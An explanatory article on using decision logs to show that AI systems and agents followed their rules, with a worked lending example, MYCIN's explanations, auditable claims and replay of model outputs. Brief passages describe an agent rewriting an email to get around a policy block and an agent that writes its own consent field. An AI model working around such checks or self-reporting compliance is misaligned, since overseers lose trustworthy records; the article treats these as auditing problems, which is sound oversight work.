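# AI decision logs as evidence that a system followed its rules, and the limits of post-hoc explanation

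## Rules, decision logs and explanations

A decision log is a record that a computer system writes as it makes decisions. Each entry gives the inputs, the rules the system evaluated, the result and the time. Lenders, insurers and public agencies use software to make many decisions about loans, claims and benefits, and some organisations now also run AI agents, which are language models that use other programs to send emails, change files or place orders. Customers, courts and regulators want to know whether these systems follow the organisation's own rules, and the decision log is usually the best evidence available.

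People easily confuse the question of whether a system followed its rules with the question of why its model produced a particular output. To answer the first, someone compares the record of a decision with the text of the rule. The second is about a computation inside the model that no written rule describes, often a calculation over millions or billions of numbers set by training. A lender may be able to prove that it refused every applicant whose risk score passed a fixed limit, while nobody at the company knows why one applicant scored so high. Conversely, an engineer might trace in detail how a network arrived at a score without learning whether the lender then applied the limit in force that day.

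*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) addresses whether an agent followed its rules by treating a claim about its conduct as a statement that a third party checks against records. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), which studies agents that learn by trial and reward, describes the limits of such checking. Re-running a recorded sequence of steps reproduces the record but gives no causal explanation, and tracing where a decision came from does not reveal the mechanism inside the network.

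### A lender with three rules

Take a lender with three written rules:

- **R1:** refuse if the applicant's debt payments exceed 40% of income.
- **R2:** send any application above 50,000 euros to a person before refusing it.
- **R3:** refuse if a learned model puts the chance of default above 0.12.

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting past data, in this case the repayment histories of earlier borrowers. Nobody wrote down the steps it follows to turn an application into a number.

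The rules are of an old and simple kind. In a draft format for exchanging rules between programs, W3C (2008), the consortium that sets web standards, defines a production rule as an "if" part, which holds the condition, and a "then" part. A rule engine is software that evaluates written rules against the facts of a case and returns a result. A second W3C (2008) draft, published two months later, describes the engine's cycle. The engine finds the rules whose conditions match the current facts, selects which to execute if several match, and then acts. Acting changes the facts, so the engine repeats the cycle until it reaches an end state. A rule fires when the facts meet its conditions and the engine applies the consequence.

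Suppose an applicant asks for 60,000 euros, already spends 35% of income on debt, and gets a score of 0.15 from the model. On the first pass R1 does not match, since 35% is below the limit. R3 does, so the engine fires it and the case now carries a proposed refusal. That changes the facts. On the second pass R2 matches, because the amount is above 50,000 euros and a refusal is pending, and the engine sends the case to a loan officer, who confirms the refusal. The log entry looks like this:

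| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 12 March 2026, 10:42 |
| Policy version | Lending rules, version 4 |
| Amount requested | 60,000 euros |
| Debt payments as share of income | 35% |
| Model score (chance of default) | 0.15 |
| R1 | evaluated, not fired |
| R3 | fired |
| R2 | fired |
| Result | refusal, confirmed by a person |

The policy version identifies the exact text or code of the rules in force at the moment of decision. With those rules and this entry, anyone can check the refusal by hand. But the entry does not explain why the score is 0.15. It records the score as an input, like the amount requested, and would look the same whether the model had reacted to a missed card payment, the applicant's postcode or a typing error in the income field. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) requires certain decision records to state what they do not establish. For this refusal, the record would have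 to state that it does not establish how the score arose.

How the engine selects among matching rules also affects what it logs. With a debt ratio of 45%, R1 and R3 would both have matched, and an engine that stops at the first refusal might have logged R1 and never reached R3. The applicant would be refused either way, but the log would not show whether the score alone was enough to refuse.

Logs used in practice have much the same structure. Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs*, a manual page for an open-source rule engine, gives a sample event for a request to read the address "/salary/bob". The event holds an identifier, the revision of the policy, the input, the result ("true") and a timestamp. Another field can list the rules the engine evaluated successfully. The page describes no equivalent field for rules whose conditions failed, so the lender's entry in this format could list R3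 and R2, but a reader would have to infer what happened with R1.

Most software writes logs, but most of them would make poor evidence. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes ordinary logs from audit records by who reads them. Developers use ordinary logs to find faults, while audit records are for auditors or regulators who have to reconstruct what the system did and under whose authority, perhaps years later and with access to only part of the system.

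A post-hoc explanation is an account of a decision produced afterwards, either from the model's behaviour or by asking the model itself. To explain the 0.15, the lender could run a feature attribution, a method that gives each input a number for its share in the output, or have a language model write a paragraph of reasons for the applicant. Either explanation would be created after the engine fired R3 and would not be part of the log entry.

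Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, sort explanations by where their information comes from. An explanation is introspective if it comes from the same process that produced the decision and keeps that decision's symbolic meaning. It is a post-hoc rationalisation if it comes from a separate system, or from one that watched the decision as an outside observer would. Their argument is conceptual and they report no experiment, but it is hard to dispute their central point that infinitely many explanations fit any finite set of decisions and only one matches the process that ran. They add that users may have no way to tell which kind of explanation they have, and that the difference is vital for compliance work. They also concede that a printout of every weight and activation in a neural network would count as introspective, although nobody could use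 it except on trivial problems.

### How much of the decision the log covers

The share of a decision that a rule log captures depends on how the system is built, and three designs cover most cases.

If a system uses only rules, its log can record every step from inputs to result. If the lender dropped R3, every refusal would follow from an amount, a ratio and two written conditions. The log would still not establish that the applicant's stated income was true, or that 40% is a sensible limit. Using only rules can also reduce performance. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, a controller that fused explicit rules scored 205.96 on CartPole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a cart, against 500.00 for a plain ensemble of neural networks. According to the paper, the rules made it possible to inspect each decision. A toy task is weak evidence about lending, but a lender that adds a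 learned model is similarly giving up some ability to inspect decisions in the hope of better performance.

The lender as described has the second design, in which a learned model produces a score and rules act on it. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), a scheme for controlling AI agents inside companies, shows the join between the two parts clearly. Before a rule can rely on a piece of evidence, such as an approval document, the system computes a trust score for it:

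s(e) = σ(w·φ(e) + b)

Here φ(e) is a list of features of the evidence e (such as whether it is current or signed), w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. The system accepts the evidence only if the score reaches a threshold τ and the evidence is of the type the rule requires. The matched rules then determine permission. An auditor can check the threshold and every step after it without examining the model's internals.

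So the log covers the decision from the score onward. How much it leaves out depends on the model. With a handful of weights, as in the formula, a reader could work out the score by hand. With a large neural network this isn't feasible, and the source code is little help. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) points out that the code shows the learning method but not the decision rule that the method drew from the data. In the example, the applicant's score decided the outcome, since the same rules would have let the loan through at a score of 0.11. No log entry can settle who is responsible for that score.

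In the third design, a language-model agent proposes an action, such as sending a file to an outside address, and a checker compares the proposal with the rules before anything happens. The harness, the software that runs the agent and calls its tools, usually writes the log. The log records whether the action was permitted, but not how the model came to propose it, and often not whether the content was any good.

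Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, give an example from drug manufacturing. When something goes wrong in production, a language model classifies the severity as minor, major or critical, and a critical rating triggers a mandatory report to the regulator. The rule layer checks that the answer is one of the three permitted words and that the reporting condition holds, and it prompts the model again if either check fails. It cannot confirm that the rating is correct, so a contamination that the model wrongly rates as minor passes every check, and the log would show no rule violation.

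*Brain API* (2026) tries to measure what is missing from a log of this kind. It lists six questions an auditor might ask about a decision and counts how many can be answered from the record alone. An ordinary checker receives one proposal and admits or rejects it. Its log is enough to answer two of the questions: whether the checker admitted the request and, if not, why. It cannot show which of several capabilities the system chose, what else the system considered, whether a compliant alternative existed, or whether the system would make the same decision again. The richer record the paper proposes is enough to answer all six. The paper also chose the questions, so the comparison is not neutral. But the reason for the gap is sound, since the checker cannot log alternatives it never receives.

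Some agent logs mix records with explanations. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a log in which each entry holds the agent's identity, the intended action, the rules retrieved, the "permissibility reasoning", the compliance decision and the time. The retrieved rules record what the rule store returned, while the reasoning is the agent's own account of why the action is or is not allowed. Both are stored in the same append-only log under the same timestamp, and an auditor who gives them equal weight is treating the agent's explanation as evidence.

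### From MYCIN to procedural regularity

The practice of explaining a program's decision by showing its rules goes back to MYCIN, a 1970s medical program that advised doctors on infections and antibiotics. It began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* describes how Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in LISP, the language MYCIN was written in. The group then realised an English version would be useful to doctors. Randall Davis later turned the command into WHY and added a second, HOW.

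*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) reproduces a consultation in which the program MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and MYCIN prints rule 37, showing which conditions it has already established and which one it still has to check. When the doctor asks HOW it established that the organism can live with or without oxygen, MYCIN cites rule 27. When the doctor asks the same about the result of a laboratory stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

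MYCIN generated these replies from a structure that the group called the history tree. As the consultation ran, MYCIN recorded each goal it pursued, each rule it tried, whether the rule succeeded and, if not, which condition failed. The replies were templates, and the program filled in the blanks from the tree and the stored rules. It could therefore also explain why it had not reached a particular conclusion. When a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it could report that rule 33 requires a spherical organism and that this one was rod-shaped. The history tree was in effect a decision log, and it recorded more about failed rules than the Open Policy Agent format does. MYCIN had no learned model, so a faithful replay of its rules was nearly the same thing as a faithful account of how it reached its output.

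A trace of the rules a system applied nearly explains its decision, but "why" can ask for more than a trace. William Clancey found this out when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article, gives the example of a rule that a doctor should not prescribe tetracycline to a child under eight. The reason is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN could apply the rule every time and cite it on request, but the program did not contain this reason, and the doctors who believed and followed such rules often could not explain them either.

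Some of what the trace showed had no medical reason. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and the numbers reflected the order in which people had typed the rules in. It would ask about alcoholism before steroids because rule 535 comes before rule 543. The log of such a consultation is accurate, but a student who inferred a medical strategy from the order of the questions would be mistaken.

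In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) calls the missing justifications "post-hoc design rationales", which help people interpret and improve a rule but do not prove it correct. This replaced his earlier view that they objectively document why a rule is correct.

Kroll and colleagues came to the matter from law and computer science, with government decisions such as tax audits and visa lotteries in view. Publishing a rule, they observe, does not settle whether an official actually used it. A person whom the authorities pick for an audit can still wonder whether the rule chose them or a bureaucrat did. Their name for what such a person is owed is procedural regularity: the authority made all its decisions under one announced set of rules, consistently applied. They trace the idea to the due-process guarantee in the US Constitution, and list four things that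 technical tools, some of them cryptographic, can assure:

- The authority used the same policy for every decision.
- It fixed and recorded that policy before it knew whom the decisions would affect.
- Anyone with the policy and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
- No interested party controls any random input.

The lender can meet all four, even for R3. It can freeze the model, record the 0.12 limit before the first application arrives, and show that the same application yields 0.15 on every run. Reproducing the score this way does not explain it or show that the limit is a good one. Kroll and colleagues state that procedural regularity does not guarantee good policy, and a lender that applied a badly chosen limit to everyone alike would still have full procedural regularity.

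## Stating a rule so that records can settle whether it was followed

Nobody outside a company can test the statement "our AI agent follows our policy", because it doesn't specify the version of the policy, the actions covered or the period. If a customer produced an email from the agent's account that seemed to break the policy, the company could reply that an earlier version allowed it or that an employee had sent it.

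*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* calls a claim auditable when it specifies four things:

- the policy, and the version of it that applies
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle the claim, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
- the decision rule, which says what findings lead to what verdict

All four must be specified before anyone reads the records. Otherwise, a company could read the records first and then choose an interpretation of its policy that they satisfy. The list includes who writes the records because an agent's own record of an approval is weaker evidence than a record from a server the agent cannot alter. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of the four, so it fails this requirement whatever the logs contain.

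The scheme is adapted from accountancy. In an assurance engagement, a practitioner tests a statement that somebody else has made. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is the international standard for statements about anything other than past financial accounts. Before accepting the work, the practitioner asks whether suitable criteria exist for judging the statement and whether the evidence can be obtained. In the adaptation, the policy serves as the criteria and the logs as the evidence. It leaves out sampling, the auditor's independence and how large an error must be before it counts, so a favourable verdict is not a professional audit opinion.

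### Three verdicts

Most claims that a system followed its rules have the form "every action in this group met this rule." Such a claim has three possible verdicts.

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one authenticated action in scope broke the rule. If the breach consists of something missing, such as an approval, the record that should hold it must be complete for the relevant period.
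- **Supported:** there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each action conformed.
- **Undecidable:** neither of these holds. The auditor then names the missing record.

Suppose an agent sent 1,000 emails in a month and the auditor has matched 999 of them to valid approvals. The claim that every email was approved still lacks support, because the last one may be a breach. But if the auditor finds one unapproved email among the first ten, the claim is false regardless of the other 990. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that a single exception is enough to refute such a claim, assuming that independent systems record accurately and that the company never logs an action its agent did not take. Supporting such a claim is much harder, and a log that only the audited party writes can never do it, because that party could leave out a breach without changing the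 other entries.

The idea of an undecidable verdict comes from an earlier paper by an overlapping group, *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), whose framework judges one action at a time. They prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant log entries contains, the rule is undecidable however many events the log holds. They admit that this "is not a deep result", but it has a large practical effect because whoever designs the log decides, often without realising it, which rules anyone can check later.

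### One claim about email, five states of evidence

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* works through the example of a firm whose agent reads the documents in one matter folder, summarises them and emails files. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". The records in the example are invented for teaching.

Its policy P-7, version 3, is more specific. Each email that carries an attachment outside the firm must fall within a grant, a permission issued by the firm's authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and a signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out. The auditable claim is that, between 1 and 31 March 2026, every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an outside address met P-7, version 3. The agent keeps its own log, the authorization server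 logs grants, and the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs deliveries.

At first the auditor has only the configuration, which allows the agent to email any domain and includes an approval step. The auditor cannot settle the claim about March from this, because the settings show what the agent could do and contain no record of what it sent.

The auditor can use the logs to check individual emails. For email tx-19, the server recorded that a user approved a grant at 10:02:11, and the gateway recorded delivery at 10:02:15. The agent's log lists the same grant, and the recipient and hash match in all three records, so this email met P-7. To establish the claim, the auditor still needs to find the same match for every other delivery that month.

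Email tx-23 went to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log shows that someone clicked a confirmation in the chat window but identifies no grant, and the server's log contains no grant that covers the email. If the server's log is complete for the period when someone could have issued the grant, tx-23 broke P-7, which contradicts the whole March claim. The user may still have intended to send the email. If P-7 had counted a click in the chat window as approval, the missing grant would not have been a breach.

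For tx-31, the agent's log again lists no grant, but the server's log for that hour was lost during a storage migration. A grant may have existed, so the email is undecidable and reporting a violation would be an error. This rule unfortunately benefits a firm that broke its policy and lost the log, because the verdict changes from a violation to undecidable. The paper therefore has the auditor report the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping. It leaves open whether a missing record should ever count as a violation.

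In the last state, the agent's log has a valid signature and lists three external emails with attachments, while the gateway shows four from the agent's account. No grant matches the fourth. Whether it is a second violation is again undecidable, because the claim covers only emails the agent sent. The agent may have sent this one outside its logged path, or a person may have used the same account. A gateway that recorded which program sent each email could settle which happened.

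So tx-23 alone decides the claim. If it had never been sent, the claim would be undecidable because of tx-31 and the fourth email. The case shows how the definitions apply, but the paper did not test whether auditors would apply them correctly. It proposes doing so by planting known violations in complete records, deleting some of the records, and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict.

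### Rules that fields can decide, and standards that need judgment

P-7 suits this method because each of its conditions can be checked against recorded fields. The fields show whether the recipient matches and whether one time comes before another. Many policies also contain words such as "fair", "adequate" or "identifying", which are harder to check this way.

Rhodes (2026, *Not Self-Decidable*) separates the two kinds by asking whether a fixed procedure, applied to stated facts, gives the exact answer without interpretation. "Logs are retained for twenty-four months" passes this test, but "the disclosure is adequate" does not. One sentence can contain both kinds. If a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days, two timestamps are enough to check the deadline, but somebody has to judge whether a conflict is material. The distinction has little to do with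 difficulty. Counting retained logs on a thousand servers is tedious but needs no judgment, while deciding whether an email is rude does need judgment, even though most readers can do it at once.

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) contrasts a rule, a speed limit of 55 mph, with a standard, a duty to "drive at a reasonable speed". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the legal scholar Louis Kaplow's observation that rules take more work to write, because the author must settle their content in advance, while standards take more work to predict and enforce, because that task is left to others.

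"Discloses no identifying information" is a standard in this sense. A log could hold the full text of every email the agent sent, and two auditors could still disagree about whether "the only dentist in the village" identifies someone. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* lists such rules as ones whose compliance can't be verified even when the other records are complete, and Nian and colleagues leave them as an open problem. "Treat applicants fairly" is harder still, because people disagree about both what fairness requires and whether a given decision meets it.

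In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks (standard test sets) for agent safety and security. Of these, 61% had no stated requirements, and another 24% had only goals with undefined terms, such as refusing "anything unsafe". They then examined three sets of specific requirements, for an airline agent, a car's voice assistant and a medical-records assistant. Ordinary code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements in scope (74%), mostly with simple checks such as whether the customer's name matches the ticket. If code can use certain fields to check whether an action would follow a rule, an auditor can generally make the same check afterwards from a log that recorded those fields.

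The 74% figure is probably too high for company policies in general. The researchers chose two of the sets because their requirements were verifiable, and language models wrote the third. The remaining requirements concerned the agent's tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, and terms that take common sense to interpret.

Some rules look checkable from records but aren't. Rhodes describes a deployed credit agent that must not set the field "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. The field's name suggests a simple lookup, but the agent writes the field itself, so a lookup would only show what the agent recorded. When Rhodes asked four models to sort this agent's rules, they wrongly classed between 29% and 71% of the conditions needing judgment as checkable. There were only 24 such conditions, and the models, which included GPT-4o, are old, but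 a later reasoning model did worse, at 92%. An organisation that lets a model choose which of its rules to check automatically could fill its logs with passes that nobody assessed.

### What narrowing a standard costs, and why to do it anyway

An organisation can turn a standard into a rule by replacing the open term with something a log records. The email firm did this when it replaced "a person approves every external email" with P-7. Its auditable claim leaves out emails without attachments, although a confidential sentence in the body of an email could do as much harm as an attached file. It also counts one approval of a batch of documents as approval of each document.

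In an example from Hong and colleagues, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Somebody has to judge what counts as asking. Their checkable substitute blocks the compensation tools until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". A log can show whether the agent followed this rule, but the rule can wrongly block compensation or wrongly allow it. A customer who writes "I want compensation for the delay" has plainly asked but gets nothing. If the agent asks "Would you prefer a new flight or compensation?" and the customer answers "compensation", the check passes even though the agent raised the subject.

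A fairness rule can lose much of its meaning when it is rewritten so that records can settle whether it was followed. A lender could replace "treat applicants fairly" with "refusal rates for men and women differ by no more than five percentage points". A log of each applicant's sex and result would then show whether the lender complied. But the lender could meet the new rule by refusing some creditworthy men, and could still treat two women with identical finances differently. Neither woman would learn anything about her own case from a finding that the lender had followed the rule.

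Narrowing a rule may also change its meaning. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, built a program that uses a language model to turn written policies into automatic checks on an agent's actions. One telecom policy required staff to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The program produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they are legitimate. A replay over old transcripts during development exposed the mistake: the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in conversations where the agent had done its job correctly. If the rule had gone live, the decision log would have shown the system applying it perfectly.

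The "policy and version" in a claim should identify both the written text and the code that implements it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a way to compare the two. The method breaks the text into numbered requirements and checks that each has a counterpart in code. A translator that sees only the code then describes each coded rule in plain language, and comparing this description with the original requirement shows where the meaning has changed.

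Some writers think many standards should stay open to interpretation. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that words such as "reasonable" and "good faith" are meant to resist formalisation, to leave room for context and changing norms. It proposes formalising only law that can and should be executable, such as tax rules. O'Herlihy and Català, who both work at Reddit, make a similar argument about moderation there in *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026). They call the vagueness of Reddit's rules deliberate and warn that overly specific rules create loopholes.

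But the same paper contains good evidence for writing rules in more detail. O'Herlihy and Català had a language model audit 37,286 moderation decisions from one Reddit community three times, changing only how much of the rules they gave it. A decision counted as ambiguous if, by the model's assessment, the rules could also have justified the opposite one. With only the rules' titles, 18.2% of decisions were ambiguous. Short descriptions and examples reduced this to 8.8%, and the full text with exceptions to 7.4%. The share of decisions the model rated defensible rose only from 97.4% to 98.1%. Most of the reduction in ambiguity came from a few sentences of description, and none of it required replacing a rule with a threshold.

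These figures measure what one model found ambiguous, and less ambiguity does not guarantee more correct decisions. When Rhodes gave the four models more detailed instructions for sorting regulatory conditions, they agreed on 71 that they had previously disagreed about. They were right about 58% of those, compared with 49% for their earlier majority vote and 75% for answering "checkable" every time.

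The case for narrowing is strongest where an organisation makes the same decision thousands of times, because it writes a rule once but would have to interpret a standard in every case. Narrow rules also give fair warning. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites the legal doctrine that a rule can be void for vagueness if it is too unclear to guide behaviour or prevent arbitrary enforcement. The same paper describes how government agencies turn vague statutes into precise regulations, which is a form of narrowing. A lender that publishes a narrow rule gives applicants something definite to hold it to, but it misleads people if it then advertises the result under the old, broader wording, for instance by announcing that records prove its lending is fair.

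Rule-writers can often narrow only part of a standard. *Sapien* (2026), a system that enforces policies on agents, does this for the task of summarising a document and emailing the summary to Alice. Ordinary code ensures that the agent reads only that document and sends one email to Alice's address. A language model then answers yes or no to whether the summary is faithful to the document. Its answer can block the email but cannot permit anything the code forbids. An auditor can use the log's fields to check the part enforced by code, and knows that the only judgment was the model's answer about faithfulness.

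The judgment could also stay with a person. The organisation would then claim only that a named official decided each case under a stated rule and recorded the grounds at the time. According to *Record Sufficiency*, a program can check that the required parts of such a record are present, but a reader has to judge whether they are specific enough to use, and only evidence from outside the record can show that it is true. Even a sufficient record may not settle whether the decision was right. People can still agree on questions left to their judgment. In *PROBE* (2026), two of the paper's authors separately labelled 208 instances of four rules that needed judgment, and they disagreed on one.

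### The lender's R2 as an auditable claim

R2 requires the lender to send any application above 50,000 euros to a person before refusing it. A recorded field can settle whether the amount is above the limit, but the rest of the rule leaves several questions open. Is it enough for the application to reach an officer's queue, or must the officer decide something? Does the refusal happen when the engine proposes it or when the letter goes out? If the applicant asked for 60,000 euros and the lender offered 40,000, was that a refusal?

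The lender has to answer these questions before anyone opens the logs. One possible version looks like this:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim as stated | "A person reviews every large refusal" |
| Policy and version | Lending rules, version 4, R2, read as: a signed-in loan officer records a decision on the application before the lender sends the refusal |
| Actions and period | Every refusal letter sent from 1 to 31 March 2026 on an application for more than 50,000 euros |
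| Records and writers | Application register (the web portal); decision log (the rule engine); review log (the case system, which the lending team cannot edit); dispatch log (the outside firm that sends all refusal letters) |
| Decision rule | Contradicted if a letter in scope went out and the review log, complete up to that time, holds no earlier decision by an officer. Supported if the dispatch log covers every refusal letter in March and each one in scope has an earlier decision. Otherwise undecidable |
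| Out of reach | Whether the officer studied the file; whether the refusal was right |

The rewritten claim is narrower than the sentence it replaces. It doesn't cover offers of a smaller loan or applications that the lender never answers, so a lender could use either to avoid review. It also doesn't cover an applicant who splits one request into two of 30,000 euros. If these cases matter, the lender should change R2 itself, because the auditor can test only the policy that was in force.

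The log entry for the refusal of 12 March is not enough to settle whether that refusal followed R2. It gives the amount, shows that R2 fired and ends with "refusal, confirmed by a person". But R2 is about the order of two events, the officer's sign-off and the dispatch of the letter, and the entry gives only one time, 10:42, and no name. If the review log shows that an officer signed off at 10:41 and the dispatch log shows that the letter left at 14:00, the refusal met R2. If the review log for that morning is lost, the verdict is undecidable, even if the officer clearly remembers confirming the refusal.

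## What to record at each decision

The lender can't reliably add a missing time or officer's name to a log entry months later, so it has to choose the fields before the engine makes its first decision. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which deals with AI agents that write software, sets the useful target of recording enough input for someone to re-evaluate the choice. For the lender, that means a stranger could use the entry and version 4 of the rules to work through the case and reach the same result.

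### Facts and the choice of rules

A rule engine first gathers the facts of the case. The lender's engine takes the amount from a web form, the income from payslips, the debts from a credit bureau and the score from the model. The log should record each value as the engine received it, and its source. If the 35% figure turns out to be wrong, the source shows whether to check the applicant's information, the bureau's data or the lender's own arithmetic.

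*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026), a design for controlling agents in business workflows, treats where a fact came from and whether it is true as separate questions. Its checks can detect statements that contradict the recorded facts or have no support in them, but they cannot establish that a fact is correct, so the system refers that question elsewhere.

The engine also has to determine which version of the rules applies. Suppose version 4 took effect on 1 March and an application arrived on 27 February. A transition rule determines whether version 3 or version 4 governs it. In *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, the controller selects a version only if its date, transition rule and scope all fit the case, and otherwise treats the case as a failure. An auditor could not check that choice if the entry gave the version but not the date of the application.

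### Rules that did not fire

Next, the engine tests the conditions of each rule against the facts. Many logs record only the rules that fired, which can hide a serious error.

Suppose a fault had stopped R2 from firing on 12 March, and the lender had refused the 60,000-euro application without review by a person. A log of fired rules would contain "R3 fired, refusal". A correctly handled application for 20,000 euros would produce the same entry, since R2 does not apply to it, so the log would not reveal the fault.

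Adding the amount lets a reader who knows version 4 work out that R2 should have fired. Adding the status of every rule also helps to find the cause:

| Entry for R2, with an amount of 60,000 euros | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Evaluated, not fired | The coded rule is wrong, for instance with a limit of 500,000 |
| Not evaluated | The engine stopped once R3 had produced a refusal |
| No entry for R2 | The engine loaded a set of rules without R2 |

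Approvals are even harder to check, because the list of fired rules is often empty when the lender's system correctly approves a loan. The list is also empty if the engine never ran R1 on an applicant whose debt payments take 45% of income.

Open Policy Agent's standard log has this weakness because it omits rules whose conditions failed. According to the manual, the log's list of rules also normally depends on the policy's writers having given their rules identifiers. The lender could avoid both problems by writing its policy to return the status of R1, R2 and R3 along with the decision, since the "result" field can hold any value.

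### Conflicts, exceptions and defaults

If several rules match, the engine may choose between them by priority number, by their order in a file, or by preferring a specific rule to a general one. The log needs to show which rules matched and why the engine chose the one it applied.

Suppose the lender adds R4, which exempts applicants from R1 if they pledge a house as security. An applicant with a debt ratio of 45% who pledges a house then gets the loan. If the log reads "R1 not fired", a reader will assume the ratio was below 40%. The entry should record that R1 matched and R4 overrode it.

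Exceptions are easy to code wrongly. The prototype in *Brain API* applied rules from a public library for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many computers. At first it matched the library's verdicts on 37 of 42 cases, and all five errors involved exemptions. The paper also describes two rules whose result may depend on which is evaluated first. Under one, the system preferably reuses an earlier result if the new request is similar enough, while the other requires a fresh calculation for regulatory summaries.

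The engine also needs a default for cases that no rule decides. Cedar, a language for access rules, permits a request only if some rule permits it and no rule forbids it. The *Brain API* prototype was originally based on the opposite assumption, which would have admitted every request that Cedar's "forbid" rules didn't catch. A log entry with no fired rules can therefore mean approval in one system and refusal in another, so the recorded policy version has to include the default.

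### Results, actions and overrides

The last step is to act on the engine's result, for example by sending the applicant a letter when the result is "refuse". The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* calls for a case file that records the result and the action, along with the input and any human edits, each with its time. The action may not match the result, because a person may change the result or the action may fail. A command can also report an error after making some of its intended changes, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out.

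Timestamps alone don't show which event caused another, because several programs may run at once. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes an agent system in which every event can carry a pointer to the event that triggered it. The lender could use such a pointer to link the refusal letter to the officer's confirmation.

The log should also include failed attempts. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy, changes the text and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log omits the first attempt, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent sent the email normally or worked around the block.

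When a person confirms or overrides a result, the log needs to record the person's identity, the time and the reason. A sample approval record in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) links a named analyst to the agent, the policy and its version, the time, and a hash of the item. Identity may still not be enough. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* describes a junior underwriter who has access to the system but no authority to take the action in that case. A log showing only that someone with a valid account clicked "confirm" would not reveal this breach.

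With these additions, the lender's entry could look like this:

| Part of the decision | Entry |
|---|---|
| Facts and sources | 60,000 euros (web form); debt ratio 35% (payslips and credit bureau); application received 9 March 2026 |
| Model output | 0.15, default model version 2.3 |
| Policy | Lending rules, version 4, in force from 1 March 2026 |
| Rules | R1 evaluated, not fired; R3 fired on first pass; R2 fired on second pass |
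| Conflicts | None |
| Result | Refusal proposed at 10:15 and sent to an officer |
| Confirmation or override | Officer 27, authorised for loans up to 100,000 euros, confirmed the refusal at 10:41; no override |
| Action | Letter sent at 14:00, linked to the officer's confirmation |

### What can be replayed

Replay means running the recorded inputs through the recorded policy version again to check that the result is the same. The lender's rules are simple comparisons, such as whether a score of 0.15 exceeds 0.12, so they give the same answer every time.

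Some rules read the clock or fetch data while they run, so their results can change over time. A rule that refuses applicants under 18 may give a different answer when replayed next year unless the log holds the date the engine used. Open Policy Agent has a log field that stores what each call to an outside source received and returned. But if this field makes an event too large to upload, the program drops it and sends the rest, so the log may lack the data needed to replay the decision.

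In Nakajima's system, components must not read the clock or generate random numbers directly. They must take these values from recorded events. Nothing enforces this rule during the original run, but a strict replay detects violations later by comparing new events with the recorded ones and stopping at the first difference.

Language models are harder to rerun. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which a model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The temperature, which controls randomness, was set to zero, so the model should always have chosen the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word). It gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

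The cause was rounding, which can make a result depend on the order of operations. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles several requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds figures, so one user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. When the researchers rewrote the calculations to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical.

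This made the model slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) later reported an average slowdown of 34.35% with its own version. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes another method, LLM-42, whose overhead grows roughly with the share of requests that need exact repetition. A lender could limit it to requests that feed into decisions.

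An organisation that controls its own servers can rerun a decision exactly, although different hardware or software versions may still change the results. An organisation that rents a model has less control. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that providers may replace a model without changing its name. OpenAI warns customers that identical requests can give slightly different outputs over time, and supplies a "system fingerprint" to help them track such changes.

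The safe course is to store the model's output value, along with the exact model version and any fingerprint. Even a tiny difference in the score matters near a limit, since 0.1201 leads to refusal under R3 and 0.1199 does not. Replay then uses the stored score as input to test what the rules did with it.

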